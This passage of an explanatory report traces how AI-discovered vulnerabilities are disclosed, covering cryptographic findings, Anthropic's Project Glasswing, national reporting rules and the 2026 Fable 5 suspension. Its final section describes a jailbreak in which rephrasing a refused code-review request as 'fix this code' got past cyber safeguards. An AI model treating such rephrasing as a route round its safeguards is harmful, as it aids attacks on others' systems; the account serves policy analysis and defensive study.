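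The other paper concerned factoring many keys in bulk. An attacker would first do some shared preparation, which costs about as much as breaking one key in the ordinary way, and could then break each key for about a thirtieth of the ordinary price. If C is the ordinary cost of one key, breaking n keys would cost

C + nC/30.

For a single key, this is slightly worse than the ordinary method. For 100 keys, it comes to about 4.3C instead of 100C, or about 96% less. Nobody has implemented the method, and the figures come from a mathematical model.

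Antipov describes both papers in detail and mentions no advance notice to anyone. If DeepMind gave none, the omission is fairly easy to defend. Users had been advised for years to stop signing with these keys, so in effect the replacement was available long before the finding. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that longer keys remain secure. Publication might even help if it persuades the last users to switch, though the worms of 2001 showed how many people ignore an available fix.

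### Proving a result without revealing it

Google made a different choice about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many websites. Experts have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break it, but nobody has built one that large. In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers announced that the attack would need a considerably smaller machine than earlier estimates had suggested, because they had found better circuits, the sequences of operations the machine would carry out.

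Google kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof so that outsiders could check its claim. Such a proof is a mathematical method for convincing people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement was roughly that Google had a circuit, no larger than a stated size, that correctly added two points on an elliptic curve, which is the attack's main repeated step.

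In one such proof, the finder first publishes a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit, so that she cannot swap the circuit for another one later. The fingerprint also determines a long list of test inputs, which stops her from choosing easy ones. She then runs a checking program that counts the circuit's operations and compares its answers with the correct ones. Finally, she produces a short certificate that the checking program ran properly and every test succeeded. Anyone can verify the certificate without being able to work out the circuit from it.

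The tests make a faulty circuit very unlikely to pass. If a circuit gives the wrong answer for a fraction f of inputs, the chance that it passes m random tests is

(1 − f)^m.

With f = 1% and 1,000 tests, a bad circuit has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. 1,000 tests are too few, because a dishonest finder could try millions of slightly different versions until one passed by luck. With 5,000 tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 10^22, which makes this approach infeasible.

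This kind of proof answers the old objection that a vendor can dismiss a flaw as theoretical if the finder withholds the code. It also suited this case because defenders did not need to see the circuits. The remedy in any case is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve.

The method proves only the statement that the finder chose, which in this case did not include how soon anyone could build the computer. The statement must also be one that a program can check. For example, a biologist could prove that she had a DNA sequence that passed a certain screening program, but not that the resulting protein was poisonous.

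The secrecy also does nothing about the idea hazard, because once people knew that smaller circuits existed, they could look for them. According to Coinlive, the founder of the company EigenCloud said two students on his team, helped by AI agents, had reached about 80% of Google's result over a weekend. He was launching a public competition to improve such circuits, so he had a reason to make this sound impressive. If he was even roughly right, the secrecy gave defenders little extra time. The lack of a suitable quantum computer protected them far more.

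### Two weeks for the lattice results

Most of the new post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent a new attack on some lattice problems to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break and whom to tell. Anthropic also told the US government before publishing, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

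The group published its verdict two weeks later in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer, and its advantage appears only when one of the problem's dimensions, n, becomes very large. For a fixed number of components, the running time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the NIST standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

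Two weeks was enough time for experts to determine that the standard did not need repair yet, though a repair would have taken much longer. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the strongest available settings, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. It also called for systems that let engineers replace one method quickly, and for more standards to choose from.

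CIRG resembles a coordinator in some ways, but it has no list of vendors and no power over the publication date. It mainly judged how much the finding mattered. Some members have a stake in that judgement. Vadim Lyubashevsky, for example, helped design both of the lattice standards under discussion. A competent panel would be hard to assemble without such people, and publishing the mathematics let others check their conclusions.

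There were reasons to disclose the attack even though CIRG expected others to improve it soon. Many organisations had not yet adopted the new standards, and it is easier to change course before they do. Cryptographers also needed to study the attack to find out whether the improvements mattered. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. Software finders seldom report their failures, but in cryptography a serious attempt that fails is one of the few reasons to trust a method.

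### A secret weakness in methods already in use

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile found cryptographic weaknesses that they would not publish. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

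They named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and did not reveal exactly when they had made the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. His statement is some evidence that the finding was real, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but without a public proof outsiders could not check it.

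The fix was to replace the affected methods. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The deadlines in this case are for users to finish migrating. The finders have promised no publication date, and outsiders cannot calculate how long the embargo has lasted.

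An early warning is useful even if an attack is years away, because the NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A later patch can't protect a recorded message, so one that has to stay secret for five years is safe only if no attack becomes practical in that time. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, agencies have until 2035 to finish moving, although the most important systems must change by 2030 or 2031. If an ordinary system sends its last vulnerable five-year message at the end of 2035, the old methods must hold until the end of 2040, whereas moving by mid-2027 would mean they only have to hold until mid-2032.

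The announcement went badly. An Anthropic engineer had shared a link to an unpublished CIRG statement the weekend before, and people began to guess what was in it. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk repeated a rumour about RSA with 2,048-bit keys, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency began to review claims that someone had broken it. The statement turned out to concern the lattice results. The government issued its separate warning two days later, and it was not clear at first whether the two were connected. The price of Bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

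The agencies could have avoided some of this confusion by explaining on 2 December that their warning had nothing to do with the lattice results, as the two companies did on 5 December. But an announcement without details will always leave people guessing. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should move quickly. This was good advice that businesses could follow without knowing the details, but the name of the algorithm would have been much more useful to someone deciding which of a thousand old systems to replace first.

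The case for withholding the methods is stronger than it was for the lattice results. Most people on the internet use the affected cryptography, and replacing it will take years, far longer than a standard 90-day deadline allows. But secrecy works only while nobody else finds the same weaknesses, and, worryingly, the companies' own account says that two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months. They did not reveal whether these were the same weaknesses, but either way AI models are evidently good at this kind of search.

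Anthropic and OpenAI can slow rediscovery in one way that 8lgm and Kaminsky could not, because they control a tool that other finders would use. Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards may stop some attackers, but they may also turn away cryptographers who want to test the same methods in good faith, and CIRG had just asked for more of that work. They also have no effect on models that other laboratories train, as the two companies acknowledged when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

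## Telling governments and defenders about dangerous capabilities, 2017 to 2026

The NSA helped warn the public about those cryptographic weaknesses, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into other countries' computers. Before anyone proposed that AI companies should report dangerous capabilities to governments, governments had spent years choosing whether to disclose software flaws or save them for their own hackers.

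In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a Windows flaw the NSA had reportedly kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about such losses when the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process that November.

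Under the White House charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, an agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat. The NSA runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. A board of agencies then weighs the flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it unpatched, and votes if its members can't agree. The charter gives priority to protecting the public through disclosure.

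The board has to judge how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that 5.7% of withheld flaws become public each year through someone else's discovery. At that rate, a flaw withheld for five years has about a 25% chance of becoming public this way. That figure excludes theft, which is how the Windows exploit became public.

The process also rests on executive action alone. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a critic who said this or any later administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators had introduced a bill in May 2017 to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

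### China's two-day rule and Europe's narrower one

China's government learns of far more flaws. Since 1 September 2021, vendors have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists this duty. If a fix takes 52 days, Project Zero's average for 2021, the ministry will know about a flaw for about seven weeks before users can protect themselves.

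Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced the reports from the ministry to the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. Temple-Raston (2024) points out that other intelligence agencies spend millions of dollars looking for such flaws or buying them. The Ministry of State Security's access to the reports doesn't prove that any particular attack began with one. The rule also has a defensive side, since it requires vendors to patch their products promptly and help users take precautions (Mok 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, in The Strategist, acknowledged that the rule left room for opportunistic attacks but did not present this as its only purpose. The rule can serve both purposes because a state can have its own networks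 patched quickly and still exploit a flaw in the weeks before the patch.

In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud employee followed ordinary CVD practice by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about the flaw later known as Log4Shell. In December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, because the company had not told the ministry promptly. But the two-day duty covers only vendors and their own products, and Log4j was not Alibaba Cloud's product. The rule encourages other finders to report to the ministry but does not require it. After the suspension, Chinese finders had good reason to treat reporting as required.

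The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires much less. Since 11 September 2026 it has obliged manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe incidents (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies had until then shared such information mainly by choice.

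A European agency that receives one of these reports learns of a flaw that at least one attacker already knows about, so it gains less than the Chinese ministry does. It could still misuse the report, since that attacker may be a small criminal gang and the flaw may have no fix yet. According to the European Commission, the response team that receives a report can delay sending it to its counterparts in other countries in exceptional cases. That limits leaks but doesn't stop the team itself from misusing the report. The narrow scope of the duty protects vendors better, because it limits which reports governments receive and could misuse.

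### A plan for reporting capabilities

In 2024 no American office was responsible for passing warnings about dangerous capabilities to the people who could act on them. Joe O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and then proposed such an office in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), basing their plan loosely on CVD. They call these capabilities "dual-use" because defenders may want them too.

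In the plan, the finder is usually the developer but can also be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends each serious one to a working group of defenders led by an agency that knows the subject, such as CISA for cyberattacks. The groups can include companies, so a warning about biology could reach DNA manufacturers.

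O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that, partway through training, proves far better than its predecessors at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model, and agencies use it to find flaws in power grids and other essential systems so that the owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

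The plan gives defenders extra time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Money was probably a smaller obstacle than confidentiality and legal risk. Companies feared that an agency would leak their trade secrets, and a tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime just by receiving the answer. The plan therefore includes legal protection for those who report and for whistleblowers.

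It is also harder to tell when a capability has appeared than when someone has found a flaw. Many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague, and some worried that small improvements would add up to something dangerous without any one of them prompting a report. The equities problem is worse too, because a model that finds thousands of flaws is worth more to an intelligence agency than any single flaw. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could credibly signal to other countries that it won't weaponize a capability. They list this among possible responses, so a developer would have to report before knowing whether the government would send that signal.

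The plan was meant to improve on a reporting requirement that President Biden had created by executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had not created the proposed office by the time Anthropic had a capability very similar to the one in the example.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times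 without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

Maintainers had patched all of these before the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint, so people could later check that it had known the details in April. It also published 244 pages about the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never done this before for a model it wasn't selling. The announcement was itself an idea hazard, but Anthropic withheld the model.

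Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The other launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

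OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 gave defenders time but little they could do with it. Glasswing's partners could use the time, and the model, to repair their own code. But Anthropic chose those partners, whereas in O'Brien and colleagues' plan a public office would have chosen whom to warn. Anthropic was also discussing the model with US officials, though its relations with the federal government were troubled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Defend Against AI Cyberthreats* (2026).

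Anthropic widened access over the following months. In June it announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it began letting business customers have their code scanned by a newer model, Mythos 5, without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Customers who see only the results can repair their own code but can't direct the model to attack someone else's network.

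In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task. They blocked 46 at the level for defensive work and none at the level for authorised attacks on a client's own systems, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Safety at that level depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic approves the right people and notices if they misuse the model.

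### Found, reported, fixed

Anthropic said in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. It had confirmed another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Maintainers, companies or reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical in severity. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate holds only if the partners who didn't answer had found about as much as those who did, but organisations with the most to report may well have been the most eager to reply.

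Anthropic publishes separate counts of the flaws found and the flaws fixed in the open-source projects it scans. The May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
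| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from Anthropic in May, gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allows, some maintainers fix flaws without saying so, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

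The first reason was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 39% of those reports after more than five months. Vendors fix 85% of the flaws Project Zero reports within 90 days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because Project Zero sends fewer reports, mostly to companies with paid security staff, and checks each one. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without independent review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some were probably wrong.

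Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck was much harsher. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes and called the result a staggering failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave the same number. Garrity counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every patch that Anthropic knows about. The dashboard's higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but Garrity's main complaint, that far more flaws have been found than fixed, still holds.

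Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months. He took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, so the jump seems more likely to reflect how Anthropic recorded its own repeated findings than rediscovery by others.

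His figures on quality are more troubling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and judged six others minor. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but a reviewer may accept a flaw that a maintainer considers harmless. Data from one project aren't enough to show which rate is typical.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery he could attribute to Anthropic, and he thought this undercut the company's warnings. The low number might mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers. A successful disclosure programme would also produce a low number, because maintainers heard about the flaws before the public did.

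### Access, competition and self-interest

Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies a head start, much as the Spectre embargo had. A small security firm that competed with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks could not offer its customers the same scan, and a small cloud company had to wait while Amazon, Google and Microsoft repaired their systems. The best defence of this choice is that these companies' software runs on a huge number of machines, so fixing it also protects people outside the project. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its June partners, an attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. This justifies starting with them, but the justification weakens the longer smaller defenders have to wait.

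Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it planned to charge partners once the free credits ran out and sells a separate product that scans code. Garrity wondered from the start whether the project was mostly marketing, because Anthropic had offered so little evidence for its claims. Others have since provided some. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. These results make it hard to dismiss the capability as hype, though they don't show that Anthropic chose the right partners or the right time to widen access.

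Another criticism is that withholding the model achieved little. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Vidoc Security Lab reproduced some of the findings with public models. If so, attackers could have found those flaws too. But flaws are usually easier to find once someone has announced that they exist, and reproducing a few does not show that the public models could have found thousands.

In Glasswing, Anthropic discovered the capability, owned the model, chose who could use it and sent out many of the reports, whereas CERT/CC neither sells the software it warns about nor makes a tool for attacking it. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the right organization to do this work "in the medium term". Such a body could also decide disputes over access, which outsiders can currently take only to Anthropic.

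### An embargo that rivals can end

Like an embargo, Glasswing gave a limited group time to repair its systems first. But Anthropic could not set an end date, because it did not control when another company would build a similar model. In June 2026, it expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months.

The formula for leaks from an embargo applies here too. Suppose that each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing a comparable model without strong safeguards in any given month. A head start then has a 53% chance of lasting six months against one rival, but only a 4% chance against five. The least cautious developer determines when the head start ends, as in the unilateralist's curse. Asking partners to keep a secret does not help, because rivals can build a comparable model without learning anything from them.

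Defenders don't necessarily lose their head start when a rival developer catches up. Anthropic opened its code scanner, built on a weaker public model, to business customers on 30 April. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). If every leading developer restricts access this way, defenders keep some of their advantage until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

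Between late May and early November, maintainers patched about 100 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software each month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the roughly 4,500 reports without a known patch. Some of those reports are mistaken or describe minor flaws, and AI may soon make patching much faster. But at anything near the current rate, a one-year head start is too short, so Anthropic began to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The backlog has also led finders to rethink their disclosure deadlines.

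Anthropic has also restricted access to the newer Mythos models, and a US government directive suspended both Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for a period. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had postponed a nearly identical order in May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) attributes the delay to fears that the order would hold back innovation.

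Section 2(d) of the executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists its three tasks: coordinating software scanning so that teams don't interfere with each other, finding and confirming flaws, and deciding which flaws to fix first and helping distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

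The clearinghouse is narrower than the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. It handles flaws that a model finds, whereas their coordinator would hear about a model's new ability before anyone had used it on a large scale. A separate part of the order comes closer to their idea by inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days, again voluntarily. The order also rules out reading that part as permission for compulsory licences, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

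A shared clearinghouse could still help with the problem Glasswing ran into. If several companies' models scan the same software library, the volunteers who maintain it may receive a report of the same flaw from each company. The clearinghouse could merge these reports and send the most serious ones first. Volunteers need help writing patches more than they need more reports, so it could also find engineers to do that work.

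Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found few details about the clearinghouse when the order came out. The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. It was set up quickly, but its value to users will depend on how many patches they install because of it.

The NSA's role revives the problem the 2017 charter tried to solve. The agency advises on a clearinghouse that may hold many unpatched flaws, and it also runs the secretariat of the equities process. Companies could reasonably want a binding promise that the government will not withhold or exploit the flaws they report. Voluntary reporting gives them some protection because a company that loses trust can stop, but the clearinghouse would then lose reports of the flaws it was created to fix.

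### Legal duties to report

Some laws now require AI developers to report safety incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

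Incidents under SB 53 include a catastrophic harm that has already happened, the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model found during testing to be extremely good at finding vulnerabilities fits none of these, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. A capability like Mythos Preview's could appear in such a summary, but the summaries are usually sent only every three months, and the law does not require the state to warn the maintainers of the software at risk.

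The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, or after the developer learns that it will. This gives regulators an early and fairly objective warning of a powerful model, before any harm occurs. But the threshold measures training computation, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how well they find and exploit vulnerabilities.

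## Jailbreak reports after the Fable 5 suspension, 2026

In June 2026 the US government learned of a jailbreak in a new AI model. About a day later, it used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, to force the developer to take the model offline. Those involved had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch and had found no universal jailbreak.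 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the government knew about the planned release and did not object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the two international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

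Defenders make this request every day, but an attacker could also make it about someone else's code, because the repaired version shows where the flaw was, just as a vendor's patch does.

### Who heard first

Anthropic probably heard about the finding shortly before the government did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

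Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fix this code* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. But Anthropic seems to have had the paper in time to consult Moussouris before the export controls, since an unnamed source suggested that consulting her had helped provoke the controls. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so Anthropic could have had at most about two days' notice before Jassy's call.

Accounts of how the report reached the government conflict. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback on the model. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects other versions. The *Financial Times* reports that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised broad concerns about advanced models. WIRED reports that he called Bessent about Fable 5 specifically, and a reporter's source added that he had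 first tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called officials.

How Amazon's conduct looks depends on whether officials asked for the test. If they did, Amazon was partly working as the government's evaluator and would naturally report back. If they did not, Amazon bypassed the developer and went to officials within two days of the release, much sooner than most disclosure policies allow.

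On Friday 12 June officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at about 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei spoke to officials in three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

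Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's case the next day, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought this inconsistent, because Anthropic had argued that Mythos was dangerous enough to regulate as a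 cyberweapon. Officials didn't worry about the same weakness in other companies' models because they considered them less capable than Mythos.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If true, this would have given the government good reason to act quickly. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and the published descriptions of Amazon's work don't show a workaround that broad.

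Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government had tested Fable 5 before its launch, but if officials heard of this jailbreak on Thursday, they had little more than a day to evaluate it before they sent the letter.

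Officials may have had other reasons too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said officials did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. If these conflicts influenced the decision, the case is weaker evidence of how a government would treat a jailbreak in another company's model.

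A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Both sides agree that Anthropic defended the model when officials asked the company to take it down.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, gives the company's fuller account. Fable 5 had identified several flaws in the code and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic was defending its product, but anyone with the paper and access to those models could check these results.

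Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws, and Moussouris described only scripts for testing patches. A script can test a patch by attacking the flaw, so she and Anthropic may have been describing the same code. Even so, Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound less harmful than its later one did.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. She has unusual expertise, and she said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other people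 had to rely on her account of what it contained.

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by the next day. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) lists Moussouris and Chris Wysopal, co-author of the failed 2002 disclosure standard, among the signatories. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the suspension took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent" way to assess such risks. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but it adds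 little about the jailbreak.

Neither side published evidence on whether "fix this code" would make Fable 5 reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, which was the government's main worry. Amazon tested the technique on known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, and Anthropic's comparison used the same flaws.

The blogger thezvi, who thought there had been no jailbreak, proposed a better test using real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that other models missed. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the "fix this code" request and others using weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would add nothing to what attackers already had.

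### The new classifier

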